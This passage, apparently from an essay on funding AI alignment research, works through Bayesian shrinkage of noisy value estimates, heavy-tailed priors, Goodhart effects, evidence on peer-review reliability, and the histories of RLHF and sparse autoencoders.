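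Cooke also compares ways of combining experts' forecasts across 49 panels. Averaging the experts' best guesses gave a mean error of about 1,472 times the true quantity. Combining their full probability distributions with equal weights and taking the median gave a mean error of 3.8 times. A later paper, *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026), concludes that adding experts makes averaged point forecasts worse. A funder who averages reviewers' estimates of an agenda's value, hoping the errors will cancel, could run into the same problem.

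Neyman's description therefore fits alignment agendas better than Tadepalli's. Physicists can underestimate their errors even when they can repeat a measurement, and people forecasting an agenda's value usually have no measurement to repeat.

But Tadepalli's first objection still holds, because Neyman's striking result also depends on the normal prior. Suppose the noise level has the same lognormal distribution as in Neyman's case, but values follow a power law with α = 1.5 and a minimum of 1. An estimate of 100 then has a posterior mean of more than 99, because errors of 100 are still much rarer than values of 100. Uncertainty about the noise justifies dismissing such an estimate only if very noisy assessments produce estimates that high at a rate comparable to real hits. If the size of the noise also follows a power law, as Neyman thought possible, whether to dismiss the estimate depends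 on the two tail exponents, which funders of alignment research have not measured.

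## What if the largest claims are also the hardest to assess?

A funder should discount unreliable estimates more than reliable ones, so if the largest claims are the hardest to assess, some of them should rank below claims that look much smaller. The premise is plausible for alignment research. Evaluators can compare a modest improvement to an existing tool with past improvements, but the case for a field-changing agenda usually rests on a chain of guesses about future AI systems. How far the largest claims should fall in the ranking depends on how the errors arise and on whether the funder can tell which estimates are unreliable.

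### When shrinkage changes the order

If every estimate has a normal error with the same standard deviation σ, shrinkage changes the estimates but never their ranking. This holds for any prior, because the slope of the posterior mean with respect to the estimate equals the posterior variance of *v* divided by σ², which can't be negative. A funder who only wants to pick the top ten agendas could skip the calculation.

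Shrinkage can reverse the order of two estimates when one is more reliable than the other. In the earlier table for the normal prior, the funder kept half of an estimate when its error had a standard deviation of 1, but only a tenth when the standard deviation was 3. The noisier estimate therefore has to be more than five times as high to rank first.

Suppose the government in the earlier health example runs 1,000 precise trials, whose errors have a standard deviation of 1, and 1,000 noisy ones, whose errors have a standard deviation of 3. It knows how noisy each trial is and can afford to promote ten interventions.

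| | Ten highest raw results | Ten highest posterior means |
|---|---|---|
| Where they come from | almost certainly all noisy trials | almost certainly all precise trials |
| Average trial result | 8.4 | 3.7 |
| Average true quality | 0.84 | 1.9 |

Shrinkage more than doubles the average quality of the chosen ten. It also shows that the noisy trials were a waste of money, since almost none of their interventions could reach the top ten. Even if the interventions in the noisy trials were better by one standard deviation on average, the best-looking intervention from the precise trials would still have the higher posterior mean about 85% of the time.

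This result, which seems bad for speculative research, assumes that true quality varies equally in both groups. If the interventions in the noisy trials had true values with a standard deviation of 3, the government should halve each noisy result, as it does the precise ones. All ten winners would then come from the noisy trials, with an average quality of about 5.6. A speculative field can deserve its place at the top if the true values of its agendas vary as much as evaluators' errors in judging them.

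It is hard to know whether they do. In this last case the noisy results have a standard deviation of about 4.2. True values with a standard deviation of 1 and errors with a standard deviation of 4.1 would produce the same spread, and the government should then keep only about an eighteenth of each result. The government can't tell from the results alone which case it is in.

Heavy tails reduce the problem as long as errors are normally distributed, additive and of known size. Under a power-law prior with α = 1.5, an estimate of 100 with an error standard deviation of 10 has a posterior mean of about 97.5, so it still outranks an estimate of 95 with an error standard deviation of 1.

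### Extreme results as a sign of unreliability

The government knew which trials were noisy. In *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, Denrell and Liu (2012) study what happens when nobody knows how reliable each result is. In one model, players play a game of 50 rounds. They differ in skill and in how much success in one round raises their chance of success in the next. The players with the most wins tend to be those whose early luck led to more wins, and on average they are less skilled than players who did slightly less well.

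A simplified version shows why. Suppose half the players repeat their first result in every later round, while the other half play each round afresh. In each half, a player is equally likely to be skilled, with a 60% chance of winning a fresh round, or unskilled, with a 40% chance. A player with 50 wins almost certainly belongs to the repeating half, so the record reflects only one played round, and the player has only a 60% chance of being skilled. A player with 35 wins must have played each round afresh, and has a chance above 99.9% of being skilled.

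In *A normative theory of luck*, Liu and Tsay (2023) explain that the result holds only if skill varies less than the strength of this feedback. They also report an analysis of 8,297 acts in the US Billboard 100 between 1980 and 2008. After a top-20 hit, an act's next single reached only about number 40 to 45 on average, and the acts whose next singles did best were those that had peaked between 22 and 30. Chart positions measure popularity, not talent, so this is better evidence that exceptional success is hard to repeat than that the most successful musicians are less able.

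Passing many rounds of selection can be misleading for the same reason. In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) simulated an industry of 50 firms, each with a skill of 0 or 1 plus a fixed amount of luck. In every period, new entrants replaced the worst-performing 10%. When luck followed a normal distribution, the share of skilled firms kept rising. When it followed a Cauchy distribution, the share rose at first, then fell almost to its starting level of 50%.

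This happens because only extreme performance survives many rounds, and extreme performance mostly reflects extreme luck. With Cauchy luck, a firm whose performance is above 1 has a 67% chance of being skilled, but a firm whose performance is above 10 has only a 53% chance. The problem disappeared when Denrell and colleagues drew new luck for each firm in every period, because surviving then meant passing many separate tests.

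Funders who review shortlisted proposals a second time should therefore give the second panel different evidence, such as an attempt to reproduce the team's earlier results, rather than the same argument.

A funder can make a similar mistake when choosing evaluators. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) shows that correctly predicting a big hit can be a sign of poor judgement. Suppose 10 of 1,000 agendas are hits. A careful evaluator names 10 agendas and gets 4 right, while a reckless one names 300 and gets 7 right. If the two types are equally common, about 64% of the evaluators who foresaw any given hit will be reckless. The funder needs to count evaluators' false alarms as well as their hits.

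### Errors that multiply

So far we have assumed that errors are added to the true value. An evaluator who multiplies guesses together is more likely to be wrong by a factor, such as 3 or 10. With errors of that kind, heavy-tailed value does much less to protect the largest claims from shrinkage.

Let the estimate be *x* = *v* · exp(*ε*), where *v* is the true value and *ε* is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation *s*. The estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low. If *s* = ln 3, about two-thirds of estimates are within a factor of 3 of the true value. With a power-law prior, the posterior mean follows in four steps.

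1. Take logarithms, with *u* = log *v* and *y* = log *x*. The error now adds to the value, since *y* = *u* + *ε*.
2. Under the power law, the density of *u* is proportional to exp(−α*u*).
3. Multiplying this by the normal error density, exp(−(*y* − *u*)²/2*s*²), and completing the square gives a normal distribution for *u*, with mean *y* − α*s*² and variance *s*².
4. The average of exp(*u*) under a normal distribution is the exponential of its mean plus half its variance. So the posterior mean of *v* is *x* · exp(−(α − ½)*s*²).

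The funder should therefore multiply every large estimate by the same fraction. With α = 1.5, that fraction is about 0.30 if evaluators are typically off by a factor of 3, and about 0.005 if they are typically off by a factor of 10. Under additive normal errors, very high estimates needed almost no reduction. Here they still need one, but it is proportionally no larger for the largest claims.

Differences in reliability now matter a great deal. A claim with a typical error of a factor of 10 has to be about 60 times as large as one with a typical error of a factor of 3 to have the same posterior mean. If the least valuable agenda is worth 1, a claim of 100,000 with the larger error has a posterior mean of about 530, which is less than the 600 or so for a claim of 2,000 with the smaller error.

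The fixed fraction applies only to claims far above the prior's minimum. The formula gives a value of 5 for a claim of 1,000 with the larger error, but the claim is worth about 15 because the prior rules out values below 1. It is still worth more than a claim of 20 with the smaller error, which is worth about 7.

The fractions also depend on what "unbiased" means. If the errors average to zero, as in the definition used so far, more than half of the estimates must be too low to balance the few that are far too high. The fraction is then exp(−(α − 1)*s*²), or about 0.55 for a typical error of a factor of 3 and 0.07 for a factor of 10. A funder needs to know which kind of estimate it has, because the fractions under the two meanings differ by a factor of 14 for the less reliable claims.

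Funders should discount estimates most when they rest on long chains of reasoning. Suppose an evaluator multiplies several independent guesses, each typically off by a factor of 2 and as likely to be too high as too low. With four guesses, the typical error of the product is a factor of 4, and the funder should keep about 15% of the estimate. With nine, the typical error is a factor of 8, and the funder should keep about 1.3%. Each extra guess reduces the remaining estimate by another 38%. A funder should therefore discount an agenda that needs a new theory, a working method based on it, and companies willing to adopt the method more than an agenda that needs only willing companies, even if the first agenda's estimate is much higher.

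A log-normal prior discounts the largest claims more heavily. Suppose values have a median of 1 and a standard deviation of ln 10 in log value, and evaluators are typically off by a factor of 10. The posterior mean is then about 3.76 times the square root of the claim, so it is a smaller fraction of larger claims. The table compares this with a power law with α = 1.5 and a minimum of 1.

| Claim | Power-law value, error factor 3 | Power-law value, error factor 10 | Log-normal value, error factor 10 |
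|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 5 | 38 |
| 10,000 | 3,000 | 70 | 376 |
| 1,000,000 | 300,000 | 5,000 | 3,760 |

Within each column, a bigger claim is still worth more. The log-normal prior discounts claims of 100 and 10,000 less than the other prior does, because it makes values in the tens and hundreds fairly common. Somewhere between 10,000 and a million, it starts to discount claims more.

All of these figures assume that the error grows with the true value. Karnofsky's treatment of Pascal's mugging assumed that it grows with the claim, so a claim of any size could be made for a nearly worthless project. Under multiplicative errors, an evaluator who is typically off by a factor of 3 would have to make an error of more than 12 standard deviations to rate an agenda at a million when its true value is 1. The two assumptions differ on whether evaluators only exaggerate real value or sometimes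 see enormous value where there is hardly any. If even a small share of the very large claims are about nearly worthless projects, the fixed fraction is too generous.

### When the error depends on the value

Multiplicative errors are one way value and error can be related. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* shows that selection can't do worse than random choice, but it assumes that value and error are unrelated. Without that assumption, selection can do worse even if the evaluator is unbiased.

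Suppose half of all agendas are worth 1, and evaluators assess these correctly. The other half are harmful and worth −1, but they are confusing, so evaluators rate them 5 too high or 5 too low with equal probability. The errors average zero for both kinds, yet only harmful agendas receive the highest estimate, which is 4.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analyze the case where value and error are both normal but correlated. If *c* is their covariance, the fraction of a very high estimate that reflects real value is (τ² + *c*)/(τ² + σ² + 2*c*), which reduces to the standard formula when *c* is zero. They concentrate on cases where value varies more than error. The last column of the table applies this formula to agendas that are harder to assess.

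| Correlation between value and error | Fraction to keep if value varies more (standard deviations of 2 and 1) | Fraction to keep if error varies more (standard deviations of 1 and 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71% | 29% |
| 0 | 80% | 20% |
| −0.5 | 100% | 0% |
| −0.75 | 125% | −25% |

A negative correlation means that evaluators tend to underrate good agendas and overrate poor ones, as cautious reviewers might. If value varies more than error, the funder should shrink such estimates less, or even raise them. If error varies more, the same caution can make the estimates useless, and in the bottom row an agenda with a high estimate is probably worse than average. So a funder that suspects reviewers undervalue unusual work needs to know whether their ratings still rise with quality before adjusting those ratings upward.

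Majka and El-Mhamdi also give an example in which selection drives value towards zero. Values follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, errors follow a power law, and the largest errors usually go to the least valuable options. If the errors have a tail exponent of 1, options with estimates above 20 are worth about 0.05 on average. If the exponent is 2, they are worth about 0.0025. The lighter tail gives the worse result because, in this example, it makes a large error a stronger sign of low value. The tail of the errors alone is therefore not enough for a funder to conclude that selection is safe.

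Formal proofs are easy to check, but this helps only if the funder can see which estimates someone has verified. In the earlier example from Kwa and colleagues, evaluators assess every agenda perfectly except the ordinary ones, worth between −1 and 1, and the funder can't tell which estimates are perfect. An agenda with an estimate of 2 has a posterior mean of about 0.87, but one with an estimate of 3 has a posterior mean of only about 0.45, because a score that high more often belongs to an overrated ordinary agenda. The posterior mean climbs slowly towards 1 after that, reaching 0.56 for an estimate of 10 and 0.96 for an estimate of 100. A funder that knew which agendas evaluators could assess perfectly would choose one with a verified value of 2 over one with an unverified estimate of 100.

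A proof also settles only part of an agenda's value, because it can show that a theorem is true but not that the theorem applies to real AI systems or that developers will use it. In the example of four multiplied guesses, removing the error from one raises the fraction the funder should keep from 15% to 24%.

### What applicants learn from the winners

Applicants can often influence how hard their proposals are to assess. Suppose a funder supports the top one in thirteen by raw estimate, and estimates for ordinary proposals have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One applicant writes a vaguer, grander proposal. It is worth half a standard deviation less, but its estimate has a standard deviation of 2. This raises the applicant's chance of funding from about 8% to about 17%.

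More competition makes this worse. Liu and Tsay describe a 1991 model by the organisation theorist James March in which many firms compete to come first. As the number of competitors grows, the firm with the most variable performance becomes more likely to win, however low its average. This can happen even if no applicant is cynical, because a funder who rewards extreme estimates will keep selecting people who sincerely make them.

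Companies that run online experiments have the same problem, because teams that propose product changes often earn credit for the measured effect of the changes that pass a test. *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that engineers may test weak features because each has some chance of passing. A common threshold lets through 2.5% of features with no effect. At that rate, an engineer whose bonus for a launch is more than 40 times the personal cost of running a test gains on average by testing a feature they know is useless.

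Paying people a share of long-run value instead can also make harmful tests attractive, because the company can't charge an engineer for the full harm that a bad feature does. Liu and colleagues find that a launch bonus is sometimes necessary, and that a bonus alone is best when features are worth nothing by default. A research funder can't charge grantees for harm either, and it usually can't measure long-run value.

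Under these incentives, the company can gain nothing even when a much better set of tests was available. *Incentive Alignment in Online Experimentation* (Soumalias, Mudd and Zaidi, 2026) proves that no fixed significance threshold can prevent this worst case. In its construction, the experimenter ignores one valuable idea and spreads the available users thinly over many worthless, noisy ones. If an idea has no effect, the expected reward for testing it on one user is ten times the reward for testing it on 100. Running 100 one-user tests therefore yields a thousand times the expected reward of one 100-user test, without creating any value.

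Their first remedy is to use one group of users to decide whether to launch a feature and another to decide the experimenter's reward. The experimenter then earns nothing from a lucky result in the first group. In simulations with 1,600 ideas and imperfect prior knowledge, the company lost 42.1% of the best achievable value under the usual rewards, but only 11.6% when it held back a fifth of the users for the second measurement. A grant-maker could copy this by having one panel select proposals and another set the size of the grants, though two panels of reviewers would share more errors than two random groups of users.

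Another remedy is to shrink the score itself. Kessler (2026), in *Rewarding Noise*, compares rewarding teams on raw estimates with rewarding them on posterior means. If true effects have variance σ² and errors have variance τ² (the reverse of the notation used so far), the standard deviation of raw scores is √(σ² + τ²), so a team gains as much from extra noise as from bolder ideas. The standard deviation of posterior means is σ²/√(σ² + τ²), which rises with bolder ideas and falls with noise. Shrinkage should therefore lead teams to run fewer, more precise tests of more ambitious ideas.

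Amazon provides some evidence for this. For years its experimentation tool reported posterior means, but the prior was implausibly wide, so the estimates barely shrank. Amazon corrected the prior in 2024, and the managers of one part of its customer-facing service began to score tests by their posterior means. Kessler compared five months before the change with the same season a year later.

- The number of tests fell by about 15%, and the typical standard error fell by more than 30%.
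- The estimated spread of true effects roughly doubled on one measure and rose by about 60% on another, though the first figure is imprecise.
- Launches fell by more than half, but the estimated value of testing rose by about 60%.

In another part of Amazon that kept raw scoring, the number of tests rose, while precision and the spread of true effects hardly changed. The comparison can't isolate the effect of shrinkage, because managers changed the launch criteria at the same time. Still, ideas apparently became bolder after shrinkage began, which gives less reason to fear that it must discourage bold work.

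The result may not carry over fully to grants. Kessler assumes normally distributed effects and notes that fatter tails could make posterior-mean scoring more or less effective. Kessler also assumes that whoever sets the scoring rule can see how much the true effects of a team's ideas vary. Amazon could estimate this from its tests, but a funder of alignment research would have to judge it largely from what applicants say. Applicants who want less shrinkage have a reason to say that a few ideas in their field are worth thousands of times more than the rest.

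## How unequal is the value of research, and can hits be picked in advance?

A small share of research receives most of the citations, and reviewers can only weakly predict which projects will be in that share. Both findings have limitations, since citations measure influence rather than value, and most studies of prediction follow only funded projects. A funder can still use these findings to get rough figures for the formulas.

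### How unequal are citations?

*Gini coefficient of scientists and universities* (Frahm and Shepelyansky, 2026) uses Google Scholar data to measure how unevenly citations are spread across the papers of individual leading scientists. On average, the top 1% of a scientist's papers received 30% of the citations, the top 10% received 71%, and the bottom half received 2.7%. Citations are also concentrated within universities such as Princeton and Cambridge, where about 10% of the scientists account for roughly 65% of the citations.

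A lognormal distribution fits these averages well. If the natural logarithm of a paper's citations has a standard deviation of 1.84 (a factor of about 6.3), the top 1% of papers should have 31% of all citations, the top 10% should have 71% and the bottom half 3.3%. A pure power law fits worse, because if it matches the top 10%'s share, it gives the top 1% about half of all citations. The data probably overstate how much a new set of proposals would differ, because these scientists became famous partly by having hits, and their older papers have had longer to collect citations.

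Earlier work favoured power laws. *How Popular is Your Paper?* examined 783,339 papers published in 1981 and found a tail exponent α of about 2. In *The skewness of computer science* (2009), the tail was heavier for conference papers (α = 1.38) than for journal papers (α = 1.80), but the power law covered only the most-cited 3 or 4% of papers. (Both studies, like Newman, state the exponent of the density, which is larger by one.)

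Larger datasets have weakened the case for a power law. *Power laws in citation distributions* (2014) tested papers from 1998 to 2002 and rejected the power law in about half of all scientific fields. Where it was plausible, it usually described less than 1% of papers, with a higher exponent than older studies had found. *Distributions for cited articles from individual subjects and years* (2015) found that a lognormal and a "hooked" power law, which flattens out among rarely cited papers, both fitted better than a pure power law. *Probability and expected frequency of breakthroughs* (2018) argues that citations are lognormal even within the top 1%, and that the curve there resembles a power law until the last few points.

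The distinction matters most for the largest claims. With α = 1.38, papers become 24 times rarer with each tenfold rise in citations, however high the count. Under the lognormal above, about one paper in 160 has more than 100 times the median number of citations, about one in 11,500 has more than 1,000 times, and papers with more than 10,000 times the median are over 300 times rarer than that. So an applicant who says that a few ideas in the field are worth a hundred times the typical one is making an ordinary claim by the standard of citations, but a claim of ten thousand times would not be ordinary.

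### Why citations are a poor measure of value

Researchers cite papers for many reasons, including that a method is convenient or that they think the paper is wrong. A safety technique that a company uses privately may get no citations. Venture capital returns, which imply exponents of 1.2 or 1.3, are at least measured in money, but they show what investors earned, not how much good the companies did.

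Luck can also make citations much more unequal than quality is, through a process sociologists call cumulative advantage. Suppose two equally good papers start with one citation each, and each new author cites one of them with a probability proportional to the citations it already has. In the long run, every split between the two is equally likely, so half the time one paper ends up with at least three times as many citations as the other.

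It also magnifies small differences in quality. If two papers start with the same number of citations, and one paper's citations grow by 20% a year while a slightly better paper's grow by 30%, the better paper will have about five times as many after 20 years. If continuous growth rates follow a bell curve, citations will follow a lognormal distribution. Citations can therefore be heavy-tailed even if quality is light-tailed.

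*Nothing Deceives Like Success* (2026) simulates this kind of process in communities of 20 to 200 researchers who learn from each other, and varies how strongly they favour successful colleagues. It compares the resulting inequality with citation inequality in five real fields, after dividing each paper's citations among its authors.

Some of the growth is real, though, because an agenda that attracts many researchers gets better tools and more results. Those may be worth having even if the agenda became popular by accident. Citation data can't separate real growth from fashion, which is a problem because heavy-tailed errors are most dangerous to a funder when the true values are light-tailed.

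### Do reviewers agree with each other?

A funder who can't observe the true value of research can still estimate *w*, the fraction of an estimate to keep, by correlating the scores of two independent sets of reviewers. In the normal model, two independent assessments of the same agenda share only its true value, so their covariance is τ². Each has variance τ² + σ², so their correlation is τ²/(τ² + σ²), which equals *w*. If the two sets of reviewers share mistakes, the correlation will be higher than the correct *w*.

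The machine-learning conference NeurIPS has run this comparison twice. In 2014 its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about 10% of the 1,678 submissions to two separate committees, as they describe in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The second committee rejected 49.5% of the papers that the first accepted.

In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on 882 papers from 2021, when the conference was more than five times as large. The result hardly changed. They also calculated what would have happened if the conference had been more or less selective.

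| Papers the conference accepts | Share that the other committee would reject | Same share if both chose at random |
|---|---|---|
| Only talks and highlighted papers (3%) | 88.8% | 96.9% |
| All but the weakest acceptances (16%) | 63.2% | 84.0% |
| Actual recommendations (23%) | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| Also the strongest rejections (34%) | 42.7% | 65.6% |

The two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.586, so *w* is at most about 0.59. If scores follow a bell curve, that correlation implies that each committee would reject about 49% of the papers the other accepted, which is almost exactly what happened. For the top 3%, it implies that about 74% of picks would differ, compared with the actual 88.8%. But the committees picked only 29 and 25 such papers, with 3 in common, so the gap could be due to chance. Organisers also considered how many people a talk would interest, which may be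 harder to agree on than quality.

Ordinary noise can therefore explain why the committees agreed least about the best papers. If a few papers were vastly better than the others and errors were small, the committees should have agreed on those papers most easily. But the experiment can't rule out that a few papers were vastly better, because a review form has a maximum score, and a paper a hundred times better than a good one gets the same top mark as one twice as good.

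Researchers were no more reliable when judging their own papers. The median researcher estimated about a 70% chance of acceptance, but only about 26% of papers were accepted. Co-authors who had written several papers together disagreed about which was better around a third of the time.

Reviewers of grant proposals often agree even less. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites intraclass correlations, which measure how much of the variation in ratings comes from the proposals rather than the reviewers. The correlations ranged from 0.18 to 0.37 in nine programmes at the US National Science Foundation and from 0.38 to 0.55 in six research areas at the Austrian Science Fund.

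*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* set a hypothetical funding threshold and found that pairs of reviewers agreed on 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top ones. Part of that gap is due to chance, since two people who each reject most applications will often reject the same ones. Surprisingly, pairs with greater expertise agreed no more often.

Choosing reviewers differently may not help much either. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. Most of the factors they studied, which included reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to each other, had only small links to disagreement.

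*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, by contrast, found high agreement among experts assessing applications for an EU research scheme, even before they met to discuss them. But agreement shows only that reviewers are measuring the same thing, and they may all be making the same mistake.

### Do higher scores lead to better results?

The largest body of evidence comes from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. Its reviewers give each application a percentile score, where a lower number is better. In 2015 Danielle Li and Leila Agha reported that grants with better scores consistently led to more publications and citations, based on more than 130,000 grants from 1980 to 2008.

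Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, objected that the data included many grants with scores worse than 40, which would no longer win funding. They reanalysed the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better and found that the scores accounted for only about 1% of the variance in citations. A grant picked at random from the more-cited half had a better score than one from the less-cited half only 54% of the time. Even among the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% produced no citations.

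Fang and colleagues suggested that the NIH could pick out the top 20% of applications and then choose among them by lottery. That conclusion is too strong for a funder who wants to maximise expected value. In their own fitted line, each percentile point of better score goes with 9.6 more citations, so a grant with a score of 0 should average about 190 more citations than one with a score of 20. For comparison, half of all the grants had fewer than 128 citations. The scores explain little of the variance because most of it comes from a few enormous successes, which almost nothing could predict precisely, but choosing by score can still raise the average a lot.

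Some of that difference is probably spurious. Between 1980 and 2004, citations per paper roughly doubled and the NIH became more selective, so grants with better scores tend to be more recent and to come from a period when papers were cited more. Grants with scores of 2 or better produced significantly more citations than the rest, but neighbouring groups with scores between 3 and 20 hardly differed. Reviewers may have recognised a few outstanding applications and mostly guessed about the others, but the best scores may also go to well-known scientists whose work other people already cite.

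Studies limited to funded work also understate how well reviewers can judge proposals. Rejected applications have no results to count, so the data leave out the bad proposals that reviewers turned down, which are their easiest successes. For example, *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* could examine only the 227 funded applications out of 2,063.

If scores and results both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.5 across all applications, the correlation among the top fifth by score will be only 0.26, because scores there vary much less while luck varies as much as before. The NIH correlation in the top fifth was about 0.09. By the same calculation, it would be about 0.19 across all applications, which is still weak.

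The outliers lower the correlation further. If citations followed the lognormal distribution that fits leading scientists' papers, normally distributed scores that ranked every project perfectly would correlate at only 0.34 with citation counts. A correlation with the *logarithm* of citations would be fairer to the reviewers and would probably be higher than 0.19.

### Can experts predict which AI research ideas will work?

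In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) avoided the problem of samples that include only funded projects. They took research ideas about language models that experts had already rated. Human researchers had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the other 24. The ideas were randomly assigned to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each one and wrote a short paper on the results. New reviewers scored the work without knowing where the ideas had come from.

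| Score out of 10 | Average before | Average after | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, human ideas | 4.6 | 4.0 | 0.16 |
| Overall, AI ideas | 5.4 | 3.4 | −0.09 |
| Excitement, human ideas | 4.4 | 4.5 | 0.21 |
| Excitement, AI ideas | 5.7 | 3.9 | −0.32 |
| Effectiveness, human ideas | 4.8 | 4.8 | 0.02 |
| Effectiveness, AI ideas | 6.0 | 4.1 | 0.17 |

Within each group, the first scores barely predicted the second. With so few ideas, a true correlation of 0.4 could easily have gone unnoticed, but the results don't support a stronger one. The best prediction of an idea's second score would have been roughly its group's average, however reviewers had first scored it.

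The errors in the scores also differed between the two groups. A funder who took the highest scores would have favoured the AI's ideas, which ended up slightly behind the human ones, though the difference was not statistically significant. A funder who knew how much each group's scores tended to fall could have corrected for this by shrinking each group's scores towards a different average.

Si and colleagues found that the first reviewers often assumed the method would work. One wrote that the outcome was "pretty hard to predict" and that the paper's merit depended entirely on the experiments. Reviewers of the finished work paid much more attention to results, weak comparisons and how much computing the method needed.

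These were three-month projects on ways of prompting language models, and the researchers had to keep the core method even if it was failing. A team with a long-term grant could change course, but its reviewers would have to forecast further ahead.

Language models may become better forecasters than people. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested models on predicting which of two competing ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. Off-the-shelf models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3, did no better than guessing, even when they could look up related papers.

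More recent work suggests that they lacked experience. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) tested predictions against more than 2,600 experimental records, which had taken over 171,000 hours of computing on high-end chips to produce. Giving a model lessons from earlier experiments in the same setting raised the rank correlation between its predictions and the results by 0.27. Across 13 models, this could help more than switching models or allowing longer reasoning. Lessons from other settings also helped. When the models chose which experiments to run on a fixed budget, the best improvement they found was 15.8% larger with lessons from the same setting and 11.6% larger with lessons from other settings.

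Forecasters should also have to beat simple rules. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose experiments, compares their predictions with two such rules: the next score will match the last one, or it will match the best so far. Alignment agendas rarely have a previous score to use in this way. Their value depends on AI systems that don't exist yet, so neither people nor models can practise on thousands of similar cases.

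### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Two alignment agendas show that estimates of research value can be too high or too low. Both are famous cases, so they can't be used to judge how often either mistake happens.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare an AI model's answers, a reward model learns to predict which ones they will prefer, and the developer trains the main model to get high scores from the reward model. Before Paul Christiano began working on RLHF full-time at OpenAI in 2017, most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to, and many alignment researchers, thought that training AI with expensive human evaluations was impractical. Christiano saw RLHF as a basic step towards more ambitious methods, in which AI systems would help people judge work too complicated for them to assess alone.

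OpenAI was using RLHF to train its language models by the time ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and RLHF has since become a standard technique. A funder who polled experts in 2016 would probably have got a low estimate for what became one of the field's most influential agendas. A heavy-tailed prior wouldn't have corrected that estimate, just as it didn't improve the prediction for the baseball player Thurman Munson.

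Influential research doesn't necessarily improve safety. Christiano argues that researchers needed to build the simple method, RLHF, before they could study harder problems. Critics reply that RLHF made chatbots commercially successful and so drew a great deal of money into making AI more powerful. Christiano thinks ordinary training on good conversations would have worked nearly as well for making commercial chatbots. Even people who know what happened still disagree about whether the agenda did more good than harm.

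It is also hard to say how much credit RLHF deserves for progress since then. *No, alignment isn't solved*, a March 2026 article in Transformer, reports that some researchers have become much more optimistic. David Dalrymple, of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. But Adrià Garriga-Alonso, another of the optimists, stresses two factors that did not come from RLHF: models absorb an understanding of human values from the text they first train on, and developers can fail many times and learn from it.

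Some people conclude from cases like this that nobody can foresee a hit. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that it is nearly impossible to identify a theory of change in advance for the most important breakthroughs, and asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying. If hits are unforeseeable, an agenda with an extraordinary estimate is no more likely to be a hit than one with a modest estimate, so a funder should shrink both estimates almost to the average.

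### Sparse autoencoders

Individual neurons in a neural network often respond to several seemingly unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that describes the activity of many neurons as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Researchers hoped that each feature would correspond to one understandable concept.

Early results were exciting. In 2023, researchers at the AI company Anthropic broke a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 features representing things such as DNA sequences and legal language. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, tens of millions of dollars then went into the field, and some people hoped to solve alignment by tracing how a model reasons about morality. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made building sparse autoencoders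 for larger models one of its two main goals.

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and other members of that team announced that they were giving this research lower priority. They had tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect users with harmful intentions, including users who disguised their requests in ways the detector hadn't seen during training. They compared the autoencoders with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's activity directly.

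The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar disguises. A detector using a single feature failed even on its training examples. One using about 20 features did well on familiar cases but clearly worse on new ones. Retraining the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues said that this result alone would not have changed their plans, but other groups had also found disappointing results on different tasks. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could match several apparent successes. In a post about that work, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they say they were repeatedly "tricked by promising results" that vanished once they found a strong method to compare against. Their study isn't fully independent of Smith and colleagues' work, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan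 and Neel Nanda worked on both.

The evidence since then is mixed. In an artificial test where the true features were known, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, says that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations when researchers don't know what is happening inside a model, but do worse than simple methods when researchers already know which concept to look for. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still calls them a valuable tool. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) credits sparse autoencoders with teaching researchers a great deal but notes that their output is itself hard to interpret.

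So autoencoders, which might have transformed the field, have become one useful tool among several. The original bet could still have been reasonable. Smith and colleagues thought the best justification for the large investment was the chance that autoencoders would prove transformative, and a hits-based funder should reason the same way about a project that may fail. But they also suspected that the field had overinvested, and some of the early optimism came from comparisons with weak baselines.

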